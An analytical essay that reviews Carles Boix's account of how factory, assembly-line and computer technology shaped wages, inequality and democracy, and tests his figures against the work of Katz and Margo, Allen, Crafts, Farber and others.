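# Carles Boix's three eras of capitalism: Manchester, Detroit and Silicon Valley

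## Boix's argument and the Manchester era of unskilled factory labour

Democratic capitalism combines free elections under universal suffrage, competitive markets and, since 1945, a welfare state. Each adult has one vote, but people earn whatever their labour or property will fetch in the market, and the results are very unequal. A majority could in principle vote to overturn these results by taxing the rich heavily or taking their property. Political thinkers have therefore long asked whether one person, one vote can coexist with unequal market rewards.

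In the middle of the nineteenth century, writers on both sides of politics thought that democracy and capitalism could not coexist. The Whig historian and politician Thomas Macaulay told the House of Commons in 1842 that universal suffrage was incompatible with property and with civilization. Karl Marx argued in 1850 that the vote helped the classes hostile to the bourgeoisie to endanger the foundations of its society. By the 1950s the conflict looked settled, and the American sociologist Daniel Bell found "a rough consensus among intellectuals" in the West in favour of the welfare state, a mixed economy and political pluralism.

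Carles Boix is a political scientist at Princeton University who works on democracy and the welfare state. In his book *Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads* (2019) and his paper *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (2023), he argues that capitalism changed between Macaulay's day and Bell's, and that its compatibility with democracy changed as a result.

Boix's argument starts with machines, which take over some tasks and leave others to people. Machines replace the workers who did those tasks by hand. They also make a certain kind of worker more productive, so firms that buy the machines want to hire more workers of that kind, whom economists call complementary to capital. Boix argues that which kind of labour is complementary to capital shapes who has a job, what the job pays and how unequal incomes are.

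Inequality then affects how much is at stake in an election. Where most voters are poor and a few people are rich, the majority would gain much from redistribution at the expense of property owners, who therefore resist a wide franchise. Where incomes are more equal, the rich have less to lose and can accept the risk of losing an election. Employers' need for labour also has a more direct effect, because firms have some reason to support public schools if they need workers who can read, but very little if they need only manual labour. These calculations shape whether the franchise is narrow or wide and whether democracy is stable or fragile. Boix adds that general prosperity softens the conflict at any given level of inequality and that governments have choices, so he presents this chain of effects as likely rather than inevitable.

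| Era | Technology | Complementary labour | Incomes | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester, nineteenth century | Factories, steam power, single-purpose machines | Unskilled | Low wages, high inequality | Narrow franchise, class conflict |
| Detroit, about 1900 to the 1970s | Electricity, the assembly line | Semiskilled and skilled | Rising wages, falling inequality | Universal suffrage, welfare states, broad consensus |
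| Silicon Valley, since about 1980 | Computers and the internet | Highly educated | Flat wages in the middle, rising inequality | Distrust, abstention, populism |

### How the factory replaced the artisan

Manchester, in the north-west of England, was the centre of the cotton industry. Boix opens his account of the Manchester era with Richard Arkwright, who designed a spinning frame and was one of the first businessmen to set up a modern factory. Before Arkwright's time, a craftsman often made an entire product by hand. Manufacturers broke that work into small steps, gave each step to a different person, and then built machines for the steps, one after another.

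Katz and Margo (2014), in *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, show where this led. In the 1890s American workers who made curved needles for sewing machines used separate machines for cutting, pointing, grooving, clipping, bending and several other operations, and most of these machines had no other use. In a sewing machine factory at the time, only three of the fifty-seven workers were machinists who made dies and maintained the machinery. The Scottish chemist Andrew Ure had already written in 1835 that every improvement in machinery aimed to do without human labour or make it cheaper, by replacing men with women and children and trained artisans with ordinary labourers.

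The change took most of a century. According to Boix, mechanised factories dominated cotton, part of the woollen industry and iron forging by 1850. Metalworking followed around 1870, and complicated goods such as clocks and bicycles came later.

Boix bases his account of the effect on workers on American data showing that skilled workers fell from 39 per cent of the manufacturing workforce in 1850 to 23 per cent in 1910. Katz and Margo find the same numbers in samples of the population census, but their figures cover only artisans. Over the same years white-collar staff rose from 3 to 12 per cent of manufacturing employment, because large factories need managers, clerks and salesmen that workshops can do without. If artisans and white-collar staff both count as skilled, the skilled share fell from about 42 to 35 per cent, less than half the drop in Boix's figure. Katz and Margo call the pattern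 "hollowing out" because the middle shrank while the top and the bottom grew.

They found no deskilling outside manufacturing. Low-skilled jobs made up 57.5 per cent of all American employment in 1850 and 51.8 per cent in 1910. Factories were taking on more operatives, but farm labourers' share of the workforce fell faster, from 29 per cent to 14. Artisans' share dipped and then recovered to 12 per cent, roughly where it began, partly because growing cities needed builders. This is awkward for Boix's argument. His first link, from factory technology to unskilled labour, holds inside the factory, but his later links concern the incomes and votes of a whole nation. In the United States, the one country for which he gives a count, the workforce as a whole was becoming more skilled.

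Machinery also may not have caused the deskilling. Katz and Margo examined several thousand manufacturing establishments from each census between 1850 and 1880, using the share of women and children among the workers as a rough measure of unskilled labour. That share was higher in steam-powered plants, but when they compared plants of the same size, it was slightly lower in those using steam. Large plants divided work more finely, which let them use cheaper labour, while steam engines required skilled workers to install and maintain them. Boix's "technology" therefore has to include the organisation of the factory as well as its equipment, as it does in his own description of the period.

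### Wages, health and the division of national income

Greater demand for unskilled workers should, by itself, raise their pay, so Boix needs to explain why wages stayed low. The natural explanation is supply. If almost anyone can learn to mind a machine, employers do not have to raise pay to attract workers. Crafts (2020) points out in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* that Britain's population was also growing at 1.13 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820, three times the earlier rate. Crafts estimates that this growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier times.

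Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, is sceptical of explanations that rest on a surplus of rural labour. Only 36 per cent of British workers were in agriculture in 1801, against 75 to 80 per cent in the poor countries for which economists devised that theory, and British wages were high by international standards. Allen instead emphasises a shortage of capital and says little about workers' skill, which is central to Boix's argument. In Allen's account, new inventions raised the demand for capital, so profits rose and wages stagnated until investment from those profits had caught up with what the technology required.

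In *Pessimism Perpetuated*, the economic historian Charles Feinstein (1998) estimated that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s, after allowing for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of urban life. By this estimate, workers gained miserably little from seventy years of industrial growth, but their living standards stagnated rather than fell. Boix cites Feinstein but writes of a decline in workers' living conditions.

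Other historians are more optimistic. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson calculated in 1983 that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, according to UMass Dartmouth's *The Standard of Living Debate and the British Industrial Revolution* (2016). For 1780 to 1840, Crafts lists two more recent estimates of real wage growth, 46.5 per cent by Gregory Clark and 35 per cent by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf. Feinstein's figure for the same years is 12 per cent. Output per worker rose by about 38 per cent, so wages grew faster than output per worker on Clark's estimate but much more slowly on Feinstein's.

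Much of the disagreement comes from differences between price indices. *Pessimism Preserved*, a working paper, compares Clark's index with Feinstein's and combines the best components of each. The resulting index is much closer to Feinstein's. Crafts, who has no stake in the pessimists' conclusion, also sees no good reason to prefer the newer wage data. So Boix is probably right that wages grew slowly until about 1840.

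The period from 1840 to 1900 is harder to reconcile with Boix's argument. By Allen's figures, real wages rose by 123 per cent and output per worker by 90 per cent. Wages grew this quickly before the assembly line, when factories still used steam and single-purpose machines.

Boix's next piece of evidence is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers and not to owners of property. He has it falling from around 60 per cent in 1800 to 45 per cent by 1845. The dispute about this figure turns on a piece of arithmetic:

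labour share = (*w* / *p*) ÷ (*Y* / *L*)

Here *w* is the money wage, *p* the price level, *Y* real national output and *L* the number of workers. The labour share falls if real wages grow more slowly than output per worker, where *p* has to be the price of what the country produces. Allen found that the share fell from about 60 per cent to around half, but he had to use the price of what workers buy, because nobody had yet compiled a yearly series of output prices. The two prices diverged because Britain made a lot of cotton cloth, which was quickly getting cheaper. Using output prices, Crafts found that the labour share rose from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 59 per cent in 1840 and 60 per cent in 1860.

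Allen anticipated this problem. He checked his result against figures in current prices, which changes in relative prices cannot distort in this way, and the share still fell, though only from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. However, Crafts reports that Allen's later work on social tables (contemporary estimates of the numbers and incomes of each class) puts the workers' share at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846. Boix's fifteen-point drop is larger than either of these estimates shows and may not have happened.

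Crafts finds that profits rose from 17 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, at the expense of rents from land. If that is right, the manufacturers' gain came out of the landlords' share rather than the workers'.

In Boix's figures, the share of income going to the richest fifth of the British population rose before most of the factories were built and fell as they spread. It was 57 per cent in the eighteenth century, 63 per cent in 1801 and 58 per cent in 1867. Yet in the same paper Boix writes that Britain's Gini index, which runs from 0 when all incomes are equal to 100 when one person has everything, stood at around 50 and kept rising until the last third of the nineteenth century. The two measures can diverge, because the share of the top fifth doesn't reflect changes in the distribution among everyone else. But he also says that inequality peaked in the first half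 of the century, which contradicts the later date. The Gini indices in Allen's *Class structure and inequality during the industrial revolution* (2019), based on social tables that run from 1688 to 1867, rise and then fall within that span, which offers some support for the earlier date.

The remaining evidence shows a society that was very unequal before the factories came and remained so afterwards. This is enough to support the political half of Boix's argument, which requires only a high level of inequality, but not the claim that factory technology produced that inequality.

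His evidence on health is stronger, and it does not depend on the choice of price index. Crowded housing and bad sanitation raised adult death rates in the industrial towns after 1800, and life expectancy there did not return to its eighteenth-century level until the 1870s. British men were shorter on average in 1850 than in 1760. Families could earn slightly more than their grandparents had but live shorter lives in worse surroundings, which partly reconciles the wage series with contemporaries' grim accounts.

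### Who could vote, and why

The older elite opposed universal suffrage to protect its assets and social standing. The new industrialists, who had built their fortunes under laissez-faire, opposed it because they feared that a working-class majority would end laissez-faire. Jules Baroche, a leading French liberal in 1848, expected universal suffrage to bring about the triumph of socialism sooner or later. John Stuart Mill wanted workers to have representation, but not so many votes that they outnumbered everyone else. He called equal and universal suffrage a "violent remedy" because it would in effect disfranchise the higher and middle classes.

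Socialist parties, which grew from the end of the century, did little to calm these fears. They dismissed "bourgeois democracy" as an empty shell, and many of their members wanted to seize the state and nationalise the economy. Ruling groups that widened the franchise extended it to prosperous townspeople with moderate demands.

By Boix's count, only a few American states and several Swiss cantons had both universal male suffrage and reasonably competitive government before the revolutions of 1848. France and Switzerland gave all men the vote that year. By 1914, about a fifth of the world's independent states had universal male suffrage and competitive elections, and women could vote on the same terms as men in only four countries.

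These dates fit the argument loosely. Full democracy was rare throughout the Manchester era, but it had been rarer still before there were any factories, so unskilled factory labour can explain at most why existing barriers to democracy persisted. The exceptions are also a problem for the argument. Boix's figure for deskilling comes from the United States, where some states were among the first places to let all men vote. France gave all men the vote in the middle of a revolution, with no affluent working class to make it safe.

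In *Von Manchester über Detroit ins Silicon Valley* (2020), a German review of Boix's book, the sociologist Timur Ergen reads the Manchester chapter as saying that the "threat of revolution" made the gradual extension of democratic rights possible in Europe, and with it some public concern for workers' welfare. On this reading, political resistance kept mechanisation from ending in general misery.

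This mechanism differs from the one in the causal chain. In the chain, inequality makes the rich cling to a narrow franchise because they have so much to lose from a wide one. Here, inequality also makes it dangerous to refuse a wider franchise, since poor people without votes may revolt. High inequality therefore gives the rich reasons both to resist and to accept a wider franchise, and we cannot tell from the chain alone which will prevail in a given country. Politics also affects living standards, which reverses the direction of influence in the chain.

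Ergen also highlights Boix's observation that mechanisation benefited some employees. A "labour aristocracy" of clerks, engineers and skilled workers grew up alongside the insecure mass. Because they had something to lose from a revolution, an anxious government could give them the vote at less risk. Their numbers were growing well before the assembly line. In the United States, white-collar workers alone rose from 7 per cent of the workforce in 1850 to 17 per cent in 1900, according to Katz and Margo's figures.

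## Detroit: why mass production and democracy supported each other

The labour aristocracy of the nineteenth century was a minority, and employers could easily replace most other factory workers. In Boix's second era, firms came to depend on people with some schooling and a little training. Boix thinks this is why the old conflict between democracy and capitalism eased. He names the era after Detroit, where Henry Ford's engineers set up a moving assembly line for cars in 1913 and 1914.

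### New machines and new jobs

Ford's engineers combined methods that other firms already used separately. Gun makers had produced interchangeable parts, which workers could fit together without filing, since the mid-nineteenth century, but few other industries could afford the precision. Reliable electric motors, which arrived in the 1890s, ran machines at a steadier speed and made standard parts affordable. Electricity also changed factory layouts. In a steam-powered plant, a central engine drove the machines through shafts and belts, so most machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. Once each machine had its own motor, engineers could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

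The last step was to move the product past the workers, as Chicago slaughterhouses had done with carcasses since the late 1860s. In August 1913 Ford's men pulled car frames along with a rope and windlass while a team of assemblers walked beside them. By early 1914 a motor-driven chain had replaced the rope. Building a Model T took more than twelve hours of labour in 1909 and just over an hour and a half by the spring of 1914.

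Other industries adopted continuous-process machines, which carry out every step while workers only feed and watch them. Bonsack's cigarette machine, patented in 1881, raised output from four cigarettes a minute per worker to two hundred. Soap makers had used similar machines since the 1850s, so Detroit-era technology overlaps with the Manchester era by several decades.

Machines first replaced the men who hauled materials by hand, as firms brought in cranes, conveyors and trucks. The statistician Harry Jerome, whose 1934 survey Boix draws on, found that almost half of the labour-saving changes in American industry since 1900 involved moving materials. In iron and steel, the proportion of common labourers fell by about half between 1910 and 1931. Firms instead needed drivers, operators and mechanics. They also needed people to build the equipment, and the number of wage earners making machinery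 rose from 414,000 in 1899 to just over a million in 1929.

Employers wanted people who had been to high school for many of these jobs. Boix relies here on the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, who point out that such workers could read manuals and blueprints and knew some algebra, chemistry and electricity. In 1940 more than 40 per cent of young male blue-collar workers in industries that used a lot of capital or electricity, such as aircraft and oil refining, had a high-school diploma, compared with less than 15 per cent in cotton and logging.

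Mass production also favoured large corporations, which employed many accountants, managers and salesmen. The white-collar share of American manufacturing employment rose from 14.8 per cent in 1920 to 23.5 per cent in 1950 and 30.5 per cent in 1970.

The assembly line fits this picture less well. A Ford study of 1952 found that the average operation lasted between one and two minutes, and a newcomer could learn it on the spot. The demand for better-trained workers came mostly from maintenance shops, machine builders and offices. Goldin and Katz's "technologically forward" industries, those with the most high-school graduates on the shop floor, employed only 26.7 per cent of manufacturing workers in 1929, up from 20.7 per cent in 1909. Boix admits that American data on skills before 1940 are fragmentary. The shift towards semiskilled labour seems real, but before the Second World War it was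 slower than Ford's example suggests.

### Rising pay

Ford doubled his workers' pay to five dollars a day in 1914. In the car industry as a whole, the average annual wage rose from $594 in 1904 to $802 in 1914 and more than $1,600 in 1924. These figures are apparently not adjusted for inflation, and American prices rose sharply during the First World War, so workers' purchasing power grew less than their wages.

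For the wider economy, Boix compares real earnings in commerce and industry with output per hour. Between 1913 and 1937, earnings rose by 69 per cent and output per hour by almost 80 per cent. For 1937 to 1975, he gives increases of 215 and 250 per cent, which look too high. His own productivity table implies that output per hour rose by about 165 per cent in those years, and his chart, which sets 1937 at 100, stops at 300, below the levels those increases would reach. He probably mistook the level of the index for the size of the increase. If so, average pay slightly more than doubled, rather than more than tripling as his 2023 paper says. Either way, pay and productivity rose together, as his argument requires.

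Incomes also became more equal. In England and Wales the richest tenth received slightly less than half of all income in 1914 and less than 30 per cent in the late 1960s. By the 1970s their share was around 30 per cent in most advanced countries. The Gini index, which was around 50 in the nineteenth century, fell in Britain, the United States and Japan during the middle decades of the twentieth.

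### Did technology make incomes more equal?

To follow the distribution of wages over a long period, Boix uses this measure:

earnings inequality ratio = income share of the top 10 per cent, excluding the top 1 per cent ÷ income share of the bottom 99 per cent

He leaves out the top 1 per cent because most of their income comes from property. In the United States the ratio was about 0.3 in the years after the First World War, jumped to 0.36 in 1932 and fell to 0.25 by the late 1940s. In a second series, a worker at the eightieth percentile of earnings made 4.3 times as much as one at the twentieth in 1938 but 3.4 times as much in 1948, and the gap then barely changed until 1970.

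This timing is a problem for Boix. Ford's line was running by 1914, and manufacturers of household appliances adopted the system in the 1920s and 1930s, yet wages were more unequal in 1932 than in 1917. Most of the fall in inequality then took place within about ten years, and the fall ended a quarter of a century before the era of mass production did. A slow change in the kind of worker that firms want should not produce such a sudden drop. Boix does have one series that moves earlier, which shows that skilled building workers earned twice as much as unskilled ones before the First World War and 70 per cent more in the early 1920s. But builders had only mixed success with assembly-line methods.

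The same difficulty arises in Europe. The ratio fell gradually in Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden between the wars, when, according to Boix, most European industry had not yet adopted American methods.

Boix argues that technology's gains could spread only once there were enough educated workers. Enrolment in American secondary schools rose from about 20 per cent in 1900 to over 70 per cent in 1960, and Europe followed later. Across advanced countries between 1900 and 1980, he finds that a rise from minimal to complete primary schooling among men is associated with a fall in the earnings ratio from about 0.31 to 0.24 ten years later. The need for schooling may therefore explain part of the delay before the gains spread. But schooling rose and inequality fell almost everywhere in this period, and many other changes over the same years would show a similar correlation. The test also doesn't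 measure technology, which Boix identifies as the cause largely by ruling out the two main rival explanations, war and trade unions.

Boix draws on two books to present the argument that war reduced inequality. In *Taxing the Rich*, the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared countries that fought in the First World War with countries that stayed neutral. The two groups had the same average top income tax rate before 1914, but by 1920 the combatants' average was about thirty percentage points higher. Governments that had conscripted ordinary men felt obliged to make the rich contribute too, through higher taxes. Thomas Piketty, in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, emphasises how war destroyed wealth through bombing, expropriation abroad and inflation.

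Boix accepts that the wars ruined many owners of capital. The income share of the top 1 per cent fell from about 20 to 15 per cent between 1913 and 1920, and from just under 15 to 10 per cent between 1939 and 1945, with little change before or after either war. But he denies that the wars equalised wages. Between 1913 and the mid-1920s, his earnings ratio rose in the combatant countries and fell in the neutral ones, and around the Second World War it fell in both groups.

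That is a fair reply about wages. But his political argument is about what the rich stand to lose from democracy, and the ratio leaves out the people who stand to lose most. If war and wartime taxes had already taken much of their fortunes, that may have made democracy safer regardless of what was happening to wages.

The case for unions has become stronger since Boix's book appeared. The main American household survey did not ask about union membership until 1973, when unions were already in decline. Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, filled the gap with about 980,000 responses to opinion polls going back to 1936. The polls, mostly by Gallup, had asked whether anyone in the household belonged to a union.

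Union households had incomes 10 to 20 per cent higher than otherwise similar households. The advantage was largest for the least educated, whom unions recruited in large numbers from the 1940s to the 1960s. To estimate the effect on inequality, Farber and colleagues reweighted non-union households to match the whole population in education, age, race and state, and treated their incomes as those of an America without unions. By this estimate, unions accounted for about 1.3 of the 5.3 points by which the Gini index fell between 1936 and 1968, or 24 per cent. Their effect was much larger at the bottom, where they accounted for 80 per cent of the narrowing of the gap between the tenth percentile and the middle.

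The calculation assumes that union members and other people did not differ in unmeasured ways that affect pay, and that unions did not affect the pay of non-members. A second test relies less on the first assumption. The Wagner Act of 1935 legalised union organising, and during the Second World War the National War Labor Board promoted unions in plants with defence contracts. Because states had different industries, these policies affected some states far more than others. Union membership rose and inequality fell in the states most affected, and the same states showed no such pattern at other times. The Korean War also brought defence orders, but without official support for unions, and inequality did not fall. It is therefore unlikely that defence orders alone reduced inequality in the 1940s.

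These results also fit the timing of the great fall in wage inequality better than the assembly line does. The share of American households with a union member roughly doubled between 1941 and 1945, in the middle of that fall. Boix tests war and unions as separate causes, but here they overlapped, because a wartime agency helped the unions grow.

Boix's evidence against unions as the cause of falling wage inequality comes from comparisons between countries. Inequality fell at much the same pace where unions and employers bargained for a whole industry or nation as where they bargained factory by factory. He also finds no break in the trend when countries switched to centralised bargaining. But these comparisons test the level at which bargaining took place, not the strength of the unions. The United States had decentralised bargaining, yet its unions were very strong by the 1940s, when their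 contracts covered almost 70 per cent of production workers in the major manufacturing industries. Unions could therefore have caused an early fall in inequality in the decentralised countries too.

He also argues that unions could win only what productivity allowed. In 1948 General Motors and the United Auto Workers agreed to link annual raises to productivity and prices, and other industries copied them. Sweden's unions went further and demanded equal pay for similar jobs regardless of what each employer could afford. In 1970 the best-paid tenth of Swedish workers earned 56 per cent more than the worst-paid tenth, but by 1980 the gap had fallen to 34 per cent. Profits and productivity growth suffered, skilled workers objected, and in the early 1980s employers pulled out of central bargaining. Boix concludes that "the production structure and productivity trends" govern wages in the medium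 to long run.

Ergen objects that Boix presents the Detroit era as driven by technology, though he insists elsewhere that politics leaves room for choice. The objection has force because productivity limits how high average pay can be, but does not determine how employers and workers divide the money, or how workers divide it among themselves. Even at General Motors, wages followed productivity because a union had negotiated a contract that tied the two together. The Swedish case shows that unions can go too far, but also that they can greatly narrow wage differences within a decade.

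Farber and colleagues attribute roughly a quarter of the fall in the Gini index to unions. Technology and schooling could explain much of the rest, but Boix has not shown how much they do.

### How prosperity supported democracy

Whatever the cause, workers in the 1950s were far richer than their grandparents, and Boix thinks this changed what workers and owners wanted from politics. Workers whose pay rose with output had reason to protect the growth that the market delivered, and so to moderate their demands for redistribution. Owners who believed workers would be moderate had less reason to fear elections. The American engineer Frederick W. Taylor had promised something similar to Congress in 1912, when he said that employers and workers should stop fighting over the surplus and enlarge it until there was room for both higher wages and higher profits.

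In Boix's account, the welfare state became useful both to voters, who wanted schools and health care for their families, and to employers, who wanted literate, healthy workers. Ford ran a school to teach his immigrant workers English, and employed about two hundred people in a Sociological Department to check that they lived thriftily and kept clean. In *Democratic Capitalism at a Crossroads*, a review of the book, Rogobete highlights that the company now had a vested interest in developing its workers' skills.

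Boix has some evidence that democracy and the new economy supported each other. In the nineteenth century, countries where all men could vote had hardly more pupils in secondary school than other countries, except for the United States. By the middle of the twentieth century, democracies had about twice as many as non-democracies. Giving poor people the vote had not been enough to fill secondary schools before employers wanted their graduates. Democracies were also richer on average, which probably explains part of the difference. The argument explains public schools and hospitals better than old-age pensions, which do little for an employer's workforce.

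Parties moved towards the centre. In 1959 the German Social Democrats dropped Marxism from their programme and stopped calling themselves a working-class party. In the GovAI talk *Carles Boix and Sir Tim Besley on Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*, Boix used party manifestos to show that the centre-left and centre-right in advanced democracies drew closer together until the late 1980s. Until 1970 about 70 per cent of eligible voters in Western Europe voted for these parties.

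In the United States, the parties' convergence began too early for falling inequality to explain it. Political scientists have used votes in Congress to place each party on a scale from liberal to conservative. On that scale, the distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican in the House of Representatives shrank from 0.89 in 1895 to 0.47 in 1933 and 0.39 in 1947. Most of the convergence had therefore happened by the time wage inequality was at its peak. Rising living standards before the Depression, the other half of Boix's explanation, are a more plausible cause.

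### The breakdowns between the wars

Europe provides the hardest test, because many democracies there collapsed well into what should have been the Detroit era. After the First World War, 28 countries, or 42 per cent of all sovereign states, had universal male suffrage and competitive elections. By 1940 only 13 did. War caused part of the decline, but many democracies collapsed from within, among them Italy in 1922, Poland and Portugal in 1926, and Germany and Austria in 1933.

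A possible defence in the book is that the Detroit era had not yet reached Europe. Between the wars, British car plants had only a fifth to a quarter as much horsepower per worker as American ones. German car makers hardly used mass production, and Citroën was the only French car maker to use it. Even in 1950 the average Western European worker produced little more per hour than an American had in 1913. On this view, interwar Europe had adopted democracy before it had the economy to support it, while the United States, which had both, came through the Depression with its institutions intact.

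But Britain lagged far behind the United States too, and its democracy survived. Mass production was also compatible with dictatorship. According to Bunk's *The World Henry Ford Made*, a review of a history of Fordism, Hitler's regime used support and compulsion to prepare Volkswagen and other German car makers for mass production. West German democracy later benefited from factories the regime had helped to modernise.

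The defence also fails to explain democracy's recovery after 1945. In his 2023 paper Boix grants that the industrial structure of most European countries in the late 1940s was not very different from that of the 1920s. France and Italy did not regain their pre-war income per head until 1950, and West Germany did not until 1953. In the American zone of Germany, 66 per cent of people were ready to support either a communist or a Nazi government in the autumn of 1945, and 48 per cent still were in the winter of 1949. If technology and affluence determine whether democracy survives, it should have been about as fragile as it had been twenty years earlier.

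Boix completes the explanation with a pact between capital and labour. Unions restrained their demands in return for growth, and owners accepted democracy because they believed the unions would keep to that restraint. Most of the smaller countries formalised the pact in institutions where unions and employers negotiated nationally. Industrial peace helped start the postwar boom, which in turn increased support for the pact. Boix also credits the American troops stationed in Europe with stabilising the continent.

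This is a large concession to politics. In the original argument, technology raises wages and narrows income gaps, and moderation follows. Here moderation comes first and contributes to the growth that spread mass production. The pact also makes unions and bargaining institutions important, which Boix denies when he discusses wages. The two positions are compatible, because an agreement can prevent strikes and encourage investment without making wages more equal. But if the pact played this role, technology is no longer the main reason European democracy revived.

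It also affects how much of the postwar experience was luck. Torben Iversen and David Soskice hold that democracy and capitalism regularly support each other, whereas Ergen reads Boix as treating their postwar harmony as a kind of historical accident, the result of a unique technological and economic development. If the pact was essential, people could in principle make another one under different technology. Denmark's unions and employers signed a national agreement in 1934 and Sweden's in 1938, before mass production had transformed European industry, and neither democracy collapsed from within during the Depression. Two small countries are not enough to prove that such agreements save democracies, since the agreements may be easier to reach where democracy is already stable.

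## Silicon Valley: computers, unequal wages and political distrust since the 1970s

The postwar bargain between unions and employers depended on industries that needed many semiskilled workers. From the 1970s, computing became cheap enough for firms to do without many of these workers. Boix names his third era after Silicon Valley, the centre of the American computer industry, and argues that computers undid much of what mass production had done for wages and political consensus.

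### What computers did to jobs

A computer follows instructions written in advance, so it can take over routine work made up of set steps. Machine operators did such work in factories, and bookkeepers, bank clerks and travel agents did it in offices. Many of these jobs paid middling wages. Cleaning hotel rooms and caring for the elderly usually pay less but are much harder to reduce to steps. Engineers and managers are also hard to replace, and computers make them more productive, so firms wanted more of them. Employment therefore fell in middle-wage jobs and grew in high-wage and low-wage ones, a pattern economists call job polarisation.

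In Boix's figures, routine occupations employed almost 45 per cent of working-age Americans until the mid-1980s but 31 per cent in 2014. Managers and professionals rose from 28 per cent of civilian employment in 1980 to 39 per cent in 2010. American factory employment fell from a peak of almost 19.5 million in 1979 to about 12 million by 2014. Manufacturing's share of European employment fell from over a fifth in 1970 to under a tenth by the mid-2010s. The fall in routine work probably slightly overstates the effect of computers, because the routine-work percentages include people without jobs in the total, and American employment was still weak in 2014 after the financial crisis.

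Computers and cheap communications also made it easier to manage a factory on another continent. As transport costs fell too, companies split up production and moved the low-wage stages to developing countries. Toy makers were doing this in the 1970s and electronics companies in the 2000s. Boix cites estimates that trade and relocation caused about a third of the job losses of recent decades. He regards globalisation as largely another effect of technology, though governments also had to allow the imports.

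### Pay since 1975

According to Boix, American labour productivity doubled between 1975 and 2016, while median earnings stayed flat. Pay for the bottom fifth of earners fell in real terms in the United States and Britain. Americans with a bachelor's degree earned almost 50 per cent more by the end of the period, and those with postgraduate education earned twice as much. Median pay grew slightly faster in Europe and Japan, but still much more slowly than the economy.

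Garcia and Glasner (2026), in *The Chart that Explains Work in America*, track American wages after inflation from December 1982. They find that wages have risen since the mid-1990s at every level they track, from the lowest-paid tenth to the highest. The growth came in three fairly short booms, in the late 1990s, the late 2010s and the recovery from the pandemic. Wages stagnated from 1982 to 1996 and again from the early 2000s to the mid-2010s. Boix's flat series ends in 2016, at about the end of the second stagnation, so it misses most of the later growth.

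Wage inequality rose sharply only during the two stagnations. Computers do not easily explain this pattern, because firms were also buying them in large numbers during the internet boom of the late 1990s, when the median wage grew by 2.6 per cent a year. It grew by only 0.36 per cent a year in the stagnation that followed. Garcia and Glasner emphasise unemployment instead. Almost all the broad wage growth of the past three decades came when unemployment stayed at or below 5 per cent for at least three years. Technology may still explain why employers prefer graduates, but other workers can get raises when employers are short of staff.

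Demand for graduates also cannot by itself explain why the very highest earners pulled so far ahead of other well-paid people. Wages of the top 1 per cent rose by 182 per cent between 1979 and 2023, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*. That was about seven times the increase at the tenth percentile and about three times the increase at the ninetieth, where most workers also have degrees.

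After the pandemic, pay at the bottom grew faster than the median for a while, as restaurants, shops and other businesses that needed staff in person competed for workers. *Rising Inequality at the Bottom* (O'Trakoun, 2026) dates the reversal of this trend to 2023, and the lowest-paid tenth were still falling behind in the third quarter of 2025. Fortune (2025), using data from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, reported that annual wage growth for the lowest-paid quarter of Americans fell from 7.5 per cent in 2022 to about 3.5 per cent in late 2025. The writer Dror Poleg calculates that in June 2026 the typical raise was 3.5 per cent in the lowest-paid quarter and 4.0 per cent in the highest.

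Some measures exaggerate the gains at the top. In 2023 the main American household survey changed how it records very high earnings, and economists at the Chicago Fed found that this change accounts for much of the apparent jump in the best-paid quarter's average wages. The Atlanta figures leave out the affected earnings, and Poleg uses medians, which a few very high salaries barely affect. So the reversal looks real, but it is recent, and the Economic Policy Institute still found less wage inequality than in 2019.

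The pattern of job losses has changed as well. Marginal Revolution's *Facts about U.S. employment* (2025) quotes research by the economists David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers, who conclude that the American labour market is no longer polarising. Low-paid occupations are now shrinking along with middle-paid ones, while highly paid work grows. Employment in retail sales fell by a quarter in a decade, probably because of online shopping. This matters more for Boix's argument than a small change in the wage gap, because people without degrees could take cashier and sales jobs when factory and office work disappeared, and now those jobs are disappearing too.

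An earlier version of the same research, Deming, Ong and Summers's *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024), measured how much the mix of American jobs changed in each period since 1880, and found less disruption between 1990 and 2017 than in any earlier period. The job market therefore changed more in the postwar decades, yet politics was calmer. If changes in the job market cause political anger, it must matter which jobs people move into. The economist David Autor's *Work of the Past, Work of the Future* supports this reading. It found that Americans without degrees had moved from specialised middle-skill jobs into low-wage work that requires only generic skills. In the Detroit era, by contrast, many people had left farms and labouring jobs for better pay.

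### Distrust and the voters who stayed at home

In the late 1950s, almost 80 per cent of Americans thought that politicians cared about their opinions. In his 2023 paper, Boix puts the current figure at 20 per cent in the United States and 10 to 15 per cent in France, Germany and Britain. He links the decline to an economy that no longer gave people the security they had come to expect.

The American decline began too early for this to be the whole explanation. Boix said in the GovAI talk that about 60 per cent of Americans still trusted politicians in this sense in the mid-1960s, and that trust then fell during the Vietnam War. If both his starting figures are right, a third of the total decline came before the mid-1960s, while wages were rising quickly. Trust fell steeply again in the 1980s, which fits his account better. In Finland trust rose to about 40 per cent, although Finns had computers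 and foreign competition too. Boix suggests that politicians in small countries have closer ties to their voters.

Many people who had lost faith in politicians stopped voting. Abstention in Western Europe was about 15 per cent until the early 1970s and later reached about a third of the electorate. Boix broke down the figures by age and income for Finland, France and Britain, where the young and the poor were the most likely to abstain.

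Mainstream parties could overlook this loss because they watched their share of the votes cast. Two numbers determine their support among all eligible voters:

share of the electorate = turnout × share of votes cast

Mainstream parties won about 80 per cent of the votes cast for most of the postwar period. With turnout at 85 per cent, they had the support of 68 per cent of the electorate, close to the 70 per cent that Boix reports. With turnout at 67 per cent, the same share of votes represented only 54 per cent of the electorate. The parties had lost the support of about one eligible voter in seven while keeping their share of votes and seats.

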